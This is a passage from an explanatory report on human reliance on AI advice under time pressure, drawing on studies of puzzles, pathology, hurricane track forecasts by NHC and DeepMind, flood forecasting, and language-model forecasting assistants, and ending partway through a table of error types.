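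Over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points under time pressure among people who saw the advice first (p = 0.008). It rose less among people who answered before seeing the advice, and the difference between the two groups was significant under the timer. Without a timer, the order of advice made no clear difference on any measure.

A smaller experiment by the same researchers seemed to point the other way, but its result deserves less weight than the larger one's. In it, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on in alternate shifts. Over-reliance on advice shown first rose from 51% to 56%, not a statistically significant change (p = 0.13). But after working against the timer, people kept up the faster pace once it disappeared, so their untimed shifts differed little from their timed ones. Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each person only one condition in the larger experiment.

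The extra over-reliance lowered the average score surprisingly little, from 0.77 to 0.74. Bad advice came up in about 40 puzzles out of 100, so a rise of 18 percentage points means following it about seven more times, and some of those cases still earned half marks. People also worked almost twice as fast, enough to get through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16. A doctor with a full waiting room or a forecaster with a dozen storms to look at might gladly accept that trade, but a forecaster with one dangerous storm can't make up for a bad decision by making more decisions.

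Answering before seeing the advice added 14 seconds to each timed puzzle, about a third, and didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. It may have helped some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how readily they followed bad advice. On hard timed puzzles, the half who followed it more readily scored about 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to their scores. This analysis was exploratory, done after the fact on a subset of participants, so it supports trying the method on difficult storms but doesn't prove that it works.

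Two luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2022) suggest something similar. As Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, with or without automated advice. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit lowered performance whether or not people had help. When it came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only people working without advice. But people and automation together mostly did worse than the automation alone, because people overruled the advice too often or in the wrong places. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey later studied the question in a simulated medical task in which people searched for target letters.

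Asking people for a first answer has a drawback if they then have little time to reconsider. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time to study a case before giving a first answer from the time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion, two limits that other experiments combine. The effect of shortening the first period depended on the task. When the second period was short, people were more likely to keep their own answers, which was under-reliance if the AI was right.

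A forecaster with ten minutes to decide may therefore accept a bad 70% forecast too easily if she opens the tool at once. But if she studies the radar for nine minutes first, she may not have enough time left to be persuaded by a good one.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who examine tissue samples for a living and so, unlike online volunteers, have professional judgement to fall back on. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone, but the experts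 could still answer after the countdown ended. The AI was a working model that was accurate on about half the images and sometimes far off on the others.

The researchers measured the weight that each expert gave to the AI as

|final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|),

where "own" is the estimate she had made alone. If she had said 40%, the AI's figure was 60% and she settled on 50%, the weight is 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant change. When an expert and the AI disagree by 20 percentage points, however, that moves the final estimate by only about one point more.

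Some of the rise may also be noise. An expert who ignored the AI but happened to say 30% the second time would still get a weight of 0.25, and hurried estimates probably vary more between occasions. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the data with a regression that accounts for the direction in which estimates moved. The AI's figure again had more influence under time pressure, though still slightly less than the expert's own earlier estimate. Experts who were less experienced, or less confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI more.

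Time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct answers more often. A common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%. Experts abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 timed estimates and 19 of 280 untimed ones, or about 7% each. The small shift in weight helps to explain this, because moving an estimate by a point changes the decision only if the estimate was already close to 25%. The same is true of a forecast near a warning threshold.

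When experts gave up a correct answer, their average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, though not more frequent. That is possible, but the difference could easily be due to chance, because there were 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

Over all the images, the AI seems to have helped. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it, compared with 11.7 and 12.2 when they had the AI. Even under the countdown, experts using the unreliable AI were therefore more accurate on average than experts working alone without a time limit. The AI round always came second, so practice may account for part of the gain despite the two-week break.

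One finding suggests that time pressure doesn't make every bias worse. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same 28 experts to study cases in which person and AI were wrong in the same direction. Experts tended to stay closer to the AI's estimate when it was near their own. In a regression, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 when it agreed with the expert's mistaken view and 0.43 when it was further away. Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more overall, but their acceptance of its estimates depended less on whether it agreed with them. Perhaps hurried experts have less opportunity to notice that agreement. All three papers draw on the same small group, so their agreement with one another adds little confidence.

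### Raising the stakes

Forecasters face heavy consequences as well as short deadlines. Haduong and Smith initially reported that high stakes made people more careful with AI. The original version of their paper, *Raising the Stakes*, had the subtitle "Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making". It analysed 85 online workers who judged, with advice from a classifier, whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some received a flat payment, while others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for every mistake.

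When a mistake cost $0.80 from a $2 bonus, participants switched to correct advice more often than those on flat pay. When it cost only $0.10 from a $1 bonus, they were worse at sticking to their own correct answers. Neither form of payment helped them judge the reviews. Overall accuracy was close to chance, at 49% with the bonus and 48% without it.

Later versions changed the title and the conclusion. With 302 participants, Haduong and Smith found that the threat of losing money had mixed or negative effects on appropriate reliance. Participants under this pressure spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but were hardly any more accurate. The later study is larger and more credible. A duty forecaster who reminds herself how much is at stake will probably slow down, but she may not choose any better between her own view and the tool's.

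The later versions also added a 30-second limit, and their results were clearer. Time pressure lowered accuracy. When the advice came without an explanation, time pressure mainly lowered the self-reliance rate, meaning people gave up more of their correct answers. When the display highlighted the words behind the advice, or an AI wrote out its reasons, it lowered both reliance rates.

Haduong and Smith attribute this to stress, which they say made people rely more on the AI. Greater reliance could explain why participants gave up correct answers, but it should also have made them switch to the AI's correct answers more often, and participants in the groups with explanations did so less often. Haste seems to have made those participants worse at distinguishing good advice from bad, and telling them to trust the AI less would not have fixed that.

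Good choices were very hard to make in this task because half the advice was wrong and participants' own judgement was little better than chance. Participants hurried even though they had time to spare within the 30 seconds. One said that on the timed reviews "I ended up relying on the AI's decision", but looked for typing errors on the untimed ones. A visible countdown may therefore change how people work even when the limit leaves them enough time.

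### Skipped checks, first answers and old habits

Researchers offer several explanations for the effect of haste, and each has some support.

The simplest effect of time pressure is that people skip checks. Padmakumar and colleagues asked 40 freelance developers to build web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. Their "offloading score" is the share of steps saved by using AI, (*m* − *n*)/*m*, where *n* is the number of steps a person took and *m* is the number the same work would have needed without AI. A job that took 100 steps with AI and would have taken 160 without it scores 0.375. The average score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour used the AI's output with little or no change in 26% of their interactions, against 12% for those with four hours, and rejected it less often.

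These figures are consistent with people skipping checks, but a language model estimated the steps they would have taken without AI. Padmakumar and colleagues also treat the higher score under time pressure as evidence that their measure works, so the score isn't independent proof that time pressure raises reliance. They didn't record how often the AI was wrong, so it's unclear whether the developers with one hour relied on it too much or sensibly saved time.

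An experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), summarised by Salatino and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to choose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. With 12 seconds, they caught fewer of the automation's errors. The alien puzzles posed a similar problem, because a second-best medicine would pass a quick check that it worked, and only a longer comparison would reveal the better one. In the same way, a forecaster can confirm that a 70% hail forecast is plausible without knowing whether 40% would be more accurate.

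Salatino and colleagues looked for over-reliance in more serious decisions. They had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. Participants made some decisions alone and others after seeing AI advice. They chose to attack 2% of the time when an attack was clearly wrong, 60% in morally difficult cases, and 96% when it was clearly right. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of time pressure on these choices, and they don't say how often participants followed the AI.

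Salatino and colleagues did find that people felt slightly less responsible when hurried. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 71 with the 4-second limit and 73 with the 15-second one. AI advice had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75 to 69. The researchers take the effect of haste as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance. The experiment doesn't show that anyone checked less, though a person who feels less responsible might well do so.

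Anchoring is another explanation. People often start from the first figure they see and adjust away from it, and haste may cut the adjustment short. This would explain why time pressure increased over-reliance mainly when Swaroop and colleagues showed the advice first, and why people in Cao and colleagues' experiment kept their own answers when they had little time to reconsider. It also fits the pathologists' results, because their own estimates were two weeks old and the AI's figure was in effect the first one they saw.

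The hotel review results fit the anchoring explanation less well. Participants gave their own answer first, and the 30-second limit still made them abandon more of their correct answers. They may have had too little confidence in their judgement for it to anchor them strongly. Anchoring probably matters most when a person has formed a definite view or seen a definite number.

Falling back on habit has the least evidence behind it. The people who kept working fast after Swaroop and colleagues removed the timer had evidently formed a habit within minutes. If forecasters do the same, they may not resume the checks they dropped during a busy spell when the evening turns quiet. Over-reliance was also a stable trait, in that people who readily followed bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. When Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues increased the time pressure towards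 the end of a simulated missile-planning task, participants used the automation more often but did not significantly change their strategy.

Habit could instead lead experienced staff to ignore a new tool, as the fire manager quoted by Beeton and colleagues suggested. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

### How far a puzzle resembles a warning desk

None of the participants in these experiments was a weather forecaster on duty, and the differences don't all point the same way.

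Expertise should offer some protection against over-reliance. The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. A forecaster's unaided judgement is also much better than a coin toss, so she has more correct answers to defend. She also brings knowledge that isn't on the screen. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles gave people all the information they needed, whereas real decisions often depend on prior knowledge. But expertise could also increase under-reliance. The pathologists rarely accepted advice that contradicted their judgement about the 25% line, whether the advice was right or wrong.

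Most of the experiments set time limits far shorter than a forecaster's ten minutes, which is enough for a few deliberate checks. Ten seconds is barely enough to enter a number. The shift with a queue of patients is a closer match, because every minute spent on one case is taken from another. A forecaster with six storms on the map may likewise have less than two minutes for each. Rosbach and colleagues make a similar point about their own countdown, since laboratory deadlines usually take the form of a pile of samples to get through.

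The forecaster can also wait for better information, which the people solving puzzles and judging slides could not do. A new radar scan may settle the matter, and for a slower event such as a river flood, the next model run may arrive in time. The time pressure is therefore partly her choice. But if she keeps waiting, she can leave herself very little time to decide.

Finally, the AIs in these experiments were wrong much more often than a forecast centre would normally accept. In the alien puzzles, 40% of the advice was wrong or second-best. If a tool gave bad advice only 10% of the time, the same rise in over-reliance would lead people to follow bad advice in about two more decisions out of 100, rather than seven more. But those two might be the worst cases of the year, and people who rarely see a tool fail may be less likely to notice when it does.

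### A routine for ten minutes

The routine below combines these results with the arithmetic of warning thresholds. None of these studies tested the whole routine, and some steps have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Before the shift, write down the warning threshold and what the tool's percentages have meant on similar evenings. | Follows from the cost-loss rule and the tool's record. No timed experiment. |
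| 2. When a storm looks threatening, note the last useful moment for a warning and what new information will arrive before then. | Follows from the cost of waiting. No timed experiment. |
| 3. Write down a rough probability before opening the tool. | Tested on puzzles, where it reduced over-reliance under time pressure but did not clearly improve accuracy. The luggage experiments give some support. |
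| 4. Open the tool while there are still several minutes left. | Tested with non-forecasters, who tended to keep their own answers when they had little time to reconsider. |
| 5. If both figures are on the same side of the threshold, act. | Untested. It saves time, but both figures may be wrong. |
| 6. If they are on opposite sides, make one check, chosen in advance, for a fault such as an old input. | Indirect. Hurried people catch fewer of an AI's errors, but no experiment here tested a single planned check. |
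| 7. If the check finds no fault, go with whichever source has the better record on this kind of storm. | Partly tested. Following a reliable aid helped hurried operators, and following an unreliable one hurt them. |

Step 3 is the one most likely to be skipped on a busy night, because it feels like a delay. In the alien puzzles it added less than 15 seconds. The desk could make it easier by hiding the tool's output until the forecaster enters a number. If she doesn't have time to do this for every storm, she should save it for the difficult ones, since it seemed to help over-reliant participants most on difficult puzzles.

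Suppose the hail forecaster has a warning threshold of 20%. She looks at the radar for two minutes and writes down 10%. The tool gives 70%, but the page on her desk shows that this has meant about 40% on evenings like this one. Because 10% and 40% are on opposite sides of her threshold, she checks the age of the radar scan behind the forecast. It is three minutes old. Her page also shows that the tool has been more accurate than the desk's own forecasters on lines of storms. She issues the warning with five minutes to spare. If the scan had been half an hour old, she would have disregarded the tool's forecast and used those five minutes to look at the radar again.

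## Following, blending or overriding the model when sources disagree

Instead of following the tool, the hail forecaster could have averaged its corrected figure of 40% with her own 10%. The average, 25%, is still above her 20% threshold. She could also have adjusted the tool's figure for something she saw on the radar, or overridden it and kept her own estimate.

Following one source is the fastest option, and it makes sense when that source has a clearly better record on similar cases. Averaging works well when the sources have similar records but different weaknesses. To adjust a forecast sensibly, a forecaster needs specific information that the model lacks, and has to know which way and roughly how far that information should move the forecast. Overriding the model needs stronger grounds, such as knowing that it relied on a radar scan that is half an hour out of date.

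### When averaging helps

Suppose two models each misplace a hurricane's landfall by 60 nautical miles (111 km), sometimes to the east and sometimes to the west. Their average is exactly right when they miss on opposite sides and off by 60 nautical miles when they miss on the same side. If their errors are independent, each case happens half the time, so the averaged forecast misses by 30 nautical miles in the long run. If the models miss on the same side nine times out of ten, the averaged forecast misses by 54 nautical miles, so averaging helps very little.

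Real errors vary in size, and a forecaster usually has more than two models. If *n* equally good models have a typical error of σ (strictly, the root-mean-square error), and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

The table shows the result when each model's typical error is 60.

| Models averaged | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
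|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 42 | 52 | 57 |
| 10 | 19 | 44 | 54 |
| No limit | 0 | 42 | 54 |

If models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of models can do better than two independent ones. A forecaster who sees ten models agree should ask what they have in common. AI and physics-based models often start from the same analysis, so they share some errors. But in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the two kinds of model also make different types of errors because they work differently. If so, a forecaster with five AI models may gain more from adding a physics-based model than a sixth AI model, even if the physics-based one is slightly less accurate.

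A plain average of forecasts can be less accurate than the best forecast in it. If two independent models have typical errors of 40 and 80, their average has a typical error of about 45, so the forecaster would do better to follow the first model alone. Giving the first model 80% of the weight and the second 20% lowers the error to 36. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, however, the best weight for the weaker model is zero. A plain average of two independent models beats the better one only if the weaker one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to 1.3.

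Averaging probabilities can mislead even when the sources agree. Suppose hail falls on 10% of summer evenings and two sources each give it a 30% chance tonight, so their average is 30%. If both sources use the same evidence, 30% is right. But if one uses only radar and the other only unrelated measurements, each has separate evidence that triples the usual chance, and Bayes' rule puts the probability at about 62%. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. A user who takes precautions only above 50% would take them at 62% but not at 30%.

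### A season of hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has long combined models to forecast storms. Every six hours during a storm, it issues an official forecast of the storm's position and strongest winds for up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult both individual models and consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. The simplest aids average these forecasts. A more elaborate one, the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program's Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights them by each model's past performance and is designed to correct the models' biases.

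NHC also has to adjust many models before anyone can use them. For example, the GFS run that starts at noon finishes at about four o'clock, an hour after the official forecast goes out. The centre therefore shifts the previous run so that its six-hour forecast matches the storm's observed position.

AI models entered NHC's real-time operations in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares that season's official forecasts with the guidance. The table gives average errors for the official forecast, HCCA and the mean of Google DeepMind's ensemble, scored on the same cases.

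| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic track (nautical miles)** | | | | | |
| Official | 31 | 49 | 81 | 114 | 169 |
| DeepMind | 26 | 41 | 67 | 112 | 173 |
| HCCA | 31 | 53 | 87 | 118 | 162 |
| **Atlantic intensity (knots)** | | | | | |
| Official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| HCCA | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
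| **Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles)** | | | | | |
| Official | 27 | 41 | 53 | 78 | 112 |
| DeepMind | 28 | 39 | 45 | 57 | 87 |
| HCCA | 26 | 43 | 57 | 82 | 121 |
| **Eastern Pacific intensity (knots)** | | | | | |
| Official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| HCCA | 7.2 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 14.1 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model had the best track forecasts up to four days ahead. Its error at three days was 18% smaller than the official forecast's. At five days, HCCA was the best of the three and DeepMind the worst. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind was slightly behind on the first day but 27% better than the official forecast at four days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and 9–23% worse in the Pacific. How much a forecaster should have relied on the model therefore depended on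 the basin, the lead time, and whether the forecast was for track or intensity.

The same figures give a rough idea of when blending would help. Three days ahead in the Atlantic, HCCA's track error was 1.3 times DeepMind's, so averaging the two equally would probably beat DeepMind alone only if their errors had a correlation below about 0.5. The GFS's error was 1.9 times DeepMind's, too large for an equal average to help even if the errors were independent. At five days, DeepMind and HCCA were within 7% of each other, so averaging them should help unless their errors are very strongly correlated.

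The five-day results come from only 59 Atlantic forecasts and 49 Pacific ones. Successive forecasts of one storm also tend to share errors, so the small differences mean little. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because DeepMind's model was not yet available.

NHC's forecasters could consult DeepMind's output during the season when it arrived in time, but their Atlantic track forecasts were mostly less accurate than the model's own. Their reliance on the model did not meet the standard of Schemmer and colleagues, which is that a person and an AI together should outperform either one alone. But the model had no operational record when the season began. FOX Weather's *Bryan Norcross discusses how AI will become critical forecasting tool* reports that AI models were not then part of the official consensus and that NHC's director, Michael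 Brennan, planned to spend the year evaluating them. Given what the forecasters knew, it was reasonable to give a new model limited weight, even though more weight would have made their track forecasts more accurate.

Hogsett describes the official forecast as more skilful and consistent than any individual model. For Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, that was true only at five days ahead. Over 2023–25 as a whole, it was true when compared with the models that have a three-year record, which excludes DeepMind's.

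Forecasters improved on the models most when storms strengthened suddenly. The NHC defines rapid intensification as a rise in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models did and did better on a score that penalises false alarms. The best example is Hurricane Melissa, which devastated Jamaica in 2025. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the official intensity forecasts for Melissa beat every model at nearly every lead time. They predicted a landfall at Category 5, the top of the scale, almost three days ahead, when Melissa was still in Category 1. The models helped, because better regional models and the new AI ensembles had made forecasters more confident about predicting such extreme strengthening.

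DeepMind's lead in forecasting storm tracks has since grown. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary figures up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. DeepMind's track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official forecast at five days, while HCCA was the best on intensity. ECMWF's AI model predicted tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple climatology. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the single forecast, so forecasters who use the AI ensemble still have to allow for storms stronger than it predicts.

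### Hurricane Isaias

Meszaros reports that in October 2026 conventional models at first showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Averaging those positions would have put landfall around Mississippi or Alabama, between the two forecasts. A forecaster can avoid this by averaging probabilities instead. If she gives the two groups equal weight, the forecast shows a substantial chance of landfall in each area, and officials in both know to prepare.

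NHC moved towards the AI models in stages. On the morning of 7 October it shifted its track east, but the new track still lay west of both DeepMind and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Early the next day, the physics-based models were still west of the AI models. NHC kept its official track very close to the previous one and relied on DeepMind and HCCA, which had been its best track guidance that year, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026).

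Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, about 40 hours later. A straight line between the positions in that forecast crosses the coast roughly 100 km west of Destin, within an hour or two of the actual landfall time. That is close to the typical error for a forecast made that far ahead, and the hurricane warning already covered Destin. The forecast predicted 105 mph winds for Friday afternoon, and Isaias made landfall that night with winds of that speed.

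*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company. The European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Their AI counterparts did better, and DeepMind's model did best, predicting the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead. Hogsett, who led NHC's adoption of AI models, founded HurriLab in June 2026, so confirmation from someone with less of a stake would be welcome.

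Brennan told Meszaros, though, that DeepMind's model did less well on intensity than NHC's blended forecast. One storm is weak evidence about how to weight a model, but these results fit the longer record. NHC has good reason to rely on DeepMind's model for a storm's track and on a blend for its intensity.

A forecaster who blends DeepMind's forecast with HCCA may not be combining fully independent sources. NHC planned to review which models its consensus aids include before the 2026 season. If HCCA now includes DeepMind's forecast, a forecaster who treats agreement between the two as added evidence is partly counting the same forecast twice.

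### Why the official forecast moves slowly

Model forecasts can change every six or twelve hours, but NHC's forecasters prefer to change theirs gradually, which they call continuity. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2023–25 the official track forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less between updates than those of the three individual models and two consensus aids they examined. Forecasters value continuity because people plan around the forecast. A county that starts an evacuation, stops when the track shifts away and starts again six hours later loses time and probably frustrates its residents.

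Suppose new guidance puts the track 60 miles farther east, and the forecaster closes half of the remaining gap at each six-hourly update. If the shift is real, the official track is 30 miles too far west at the first update, 15 miles six hours later and less than 4 miles after eighteen hours. If the next model run returns to the original track, the official track moves 30 miles east and then 15 miles back, while the model's track moves 60 miles each way.

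Some of this caution improves accuracy by discounting swings larger than the model's errors justify, but any further smoothing reduces it. WPLG Local 10 reports that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency because officials have to make costly decisions based on every update.

Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the western islands of Hawaii in September 2026, shows how hard it can be to choose between DeepMind's model and the official NHC forecast. DeepMind's track errors were substantially smaller overall. But its early forecasts of where the storm would be at its closest approach shifted back and forth before trending east, while NHC's moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An emergency manager in Kauai might well have preferred the official forecasts, despite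 their larger average error.

Keeping a forecast close to the previous one does the most harm when a model's early jump turns out to be right, as DeepMind's early forecast for Isaias did. One remedy is to issue warnings that reflect the disagreement among forecasts, which a single track line doesn't show. According to EconoTimes, NHC issued a variety of wind and storm surge watches on 7 October because of the stronger and faster forecasts on the eastern side of the guidance, even though its own track lay farther west.

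### Two flood studies with different answers

River forecasters in the United States routinely adjust their models. Eos, a science magazine, calls this a "forecasters-in-the-loop" system, in which an expert interprets and corrects the computer's output. In a "forecasters-over-the-loop" system, forecasts are automatic and the expert steps in only if necessary. Two recent studies compared machine learning with in-the-loop forecasts and reached nearly opposite results.

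*The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares machine-learning models with forecasts that the California Nevada River Forecast Center issued for 50 sites between 2012 and 2022, from 1 to 96 hours ahead. The centre's forecasts generally beat the models on river flow, flood peaks and flood alerts. According to Eos, the models could do better at very short lead times, but their accuracy fell quickly as lead time increased. The centre's forecasters did better even when the models were given the weather that actually occurred, while the forecasters had worked from biased weather forecasts.

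McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*, compared their own model with official NWS forecasts. Human forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the model was significantly better after that.

Both studies set a harder test than the comparison of Google's flood model with GloFAS, because the baseline was a forecast that a local office had actually issued. Their machine-learning models differ. McEachran and colleagues' model first uses observed rain, temperature and river flow to estimate the present state of the catchment, then predicts the flow from that state, revising the estimate as new measurements arrive. This revision is part of what a human forecaster does when she notices that a river is running higher than the computer predicted. Eos attributes the forecasters' success in California and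 Nevada largely to this kind of correction, which the models there could not make themselves.

The river and the forecasting office may matter as much. Forecasters who know when a dam will release water have an advantage over a model that lacks this information, more so on some rivers than others. Rainfall inputs matter too, particularly beyond the first day, when much of the water has yet to fall. Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' experience with keeping forecasts reliable despite poor rainfall predictions. Where forecasters have less of this experience, or start from a weaker physics-based model, a learned model could overtake them after 12 or 18 hours.

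Both studies compare a person using a physics-based model with machine learning alone, so they can't show how well a forecaster would do with both models. A flood centre would have to test this on its own rivers, scoring each lead time separately. If it found the same pattern as McEachran and colleagues, it could follow its forecasters for the first 12 hours and gradually shift the weight to the machine learning model over the next six. An abrupt switch would put a jump in the forecast that didn't reflect a change in the river.

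### What happens when people adjust forecasts by hand

Businesses keep some of the best records of manual adjustments because their planners regularly change computer forecasts of product sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were less likely than downward ones to improve the forecast and more likely to move it in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic when they made them.

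A large adjustment to a model's forecast probably has a specific reason behind it, such as a promotion missing from the model's data. Small adjustments look more like tinkering, and they can't help much, since moving a forecast from 100 to 103 reduces its error by at most 3.

Planners seem to treat AI forecasts in much the same way. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating Human Behaviour in Response to AI Recommendations for Judgemental Forecasting*, studied a large retailer whose planners could change AI forecasts. Large upward adjustments were common but often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally more accurate.

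A hail forecaster may raise the model's probability because she dreads missing a storm. But her warning threshold already accounts for the harm a missed storm would do, so raising the probability counts that harm twice. If the desk logged the size and direction of each adjustment, and the reason for it, it could see after a season which reasons had improved its forecasts and stop adjusting for the others.

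### Giving up on a model, or deferring to it

People often abandon a model because they have seen it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had participants choose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

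The same researchers reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. Being allowed to move a student's predicted test ranking by two percentiles was almost as attractive as being allowed to move it by ten. A forecast office could let staff adjust a good model's forecasts within similarly narrow limits. It would still need a separate way to override the model when an input has failed, because a small adjustment is no use then.

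Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency and called it *Algorithm Appreciation*. In their experiments, ordinary people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

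The two findings are compatible, since many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the model's errors, while Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had only its advice. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, combined the results of 163 studies and found that people tend to prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Hail forecasting doesn't call for personal treatment, so a forecaster's attitude probably depends mostly on how capable she thinks the tool is. One bad miss can change that opinion far more than it should. If the tool was right in 80 of the 100 cases she has logged, one more miss lowers its success rate to about 79%.

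### Language models as forecasting assistants

The AI tools discussed so far produce a number or a map. A language model can also discuss a forecast, and this seems to help people even when its advice is poor. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 991 people, who answered forecasting questions with the help of an AI assistant. One assistant followed the methods of highly accurate forecasters, and another was instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group used an older model that offered no forecasts. The first two assistants each improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. Excluding one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the gains were about 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one.

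Some of the benefit may therefore come from thinking a question through with an assistant rather than from the quality of its figures. However, the participants weren't working on a warning desk and didn't have to answer within ten minutes. The experiment also used models from 2023, and today's are far more capable, so the benefit and the best way to use the models may have changed.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), by another group led by Schoenegger, tested a way of blending human and machine forecasts. Showing two language models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17–28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. A likely reason is that a model that has seen the human forecast partly copies its error, and so loses some of the independence that makes averaging useful.

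Language models may also help with flood forecasting. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Community HydroAgent*, built a system in which a language model compares an approaching flood with similar past ones and estimates a range for its peak and total volume. Those ranges guide the choice of settings for a conventional river model, which does the calculation. In tests on past floods in the South Yamhill basin in Oregon, the observed peak fell within the range, or within 5% of it, in 10 of 14 floods, and the observed volume did in 11. Removing the language model's contribution made the simulated flows less accurate with all five language models they tried.

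The system pauses three times for a forecaster's approval. If she wrote down her own estimate of the peak before seeing the system's, as in the ten-minute routine, the two figures she combined would be closer to independent, and she could use a large gap between them to decide where to look for a mistake.

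## How misplaced reliance turns into errors, and the signs of each kind

Misplaced reliance often does no harm, because a badly calibrated forecast can still fall on the right side of the warning threshold. It causes harm only if the mistake changes what someone does and nobody catches it in time. This can happen in at least five ways, each with a different sign that a supervisor can look for without watching every decision.

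| Error | Chain of events | Sign a supervisor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a wrong output | The tool is wrong, the user acts on it, and later evidence doesn't change her mind | Results keep missing the forecast, but the same source stays in use |
| Failing to act because the tool gave no alert | The tool misses an event, and the user takes the lack of an alert as reassurance | Staff respond more slowly to cases without an alert than they did before the tool arrived |
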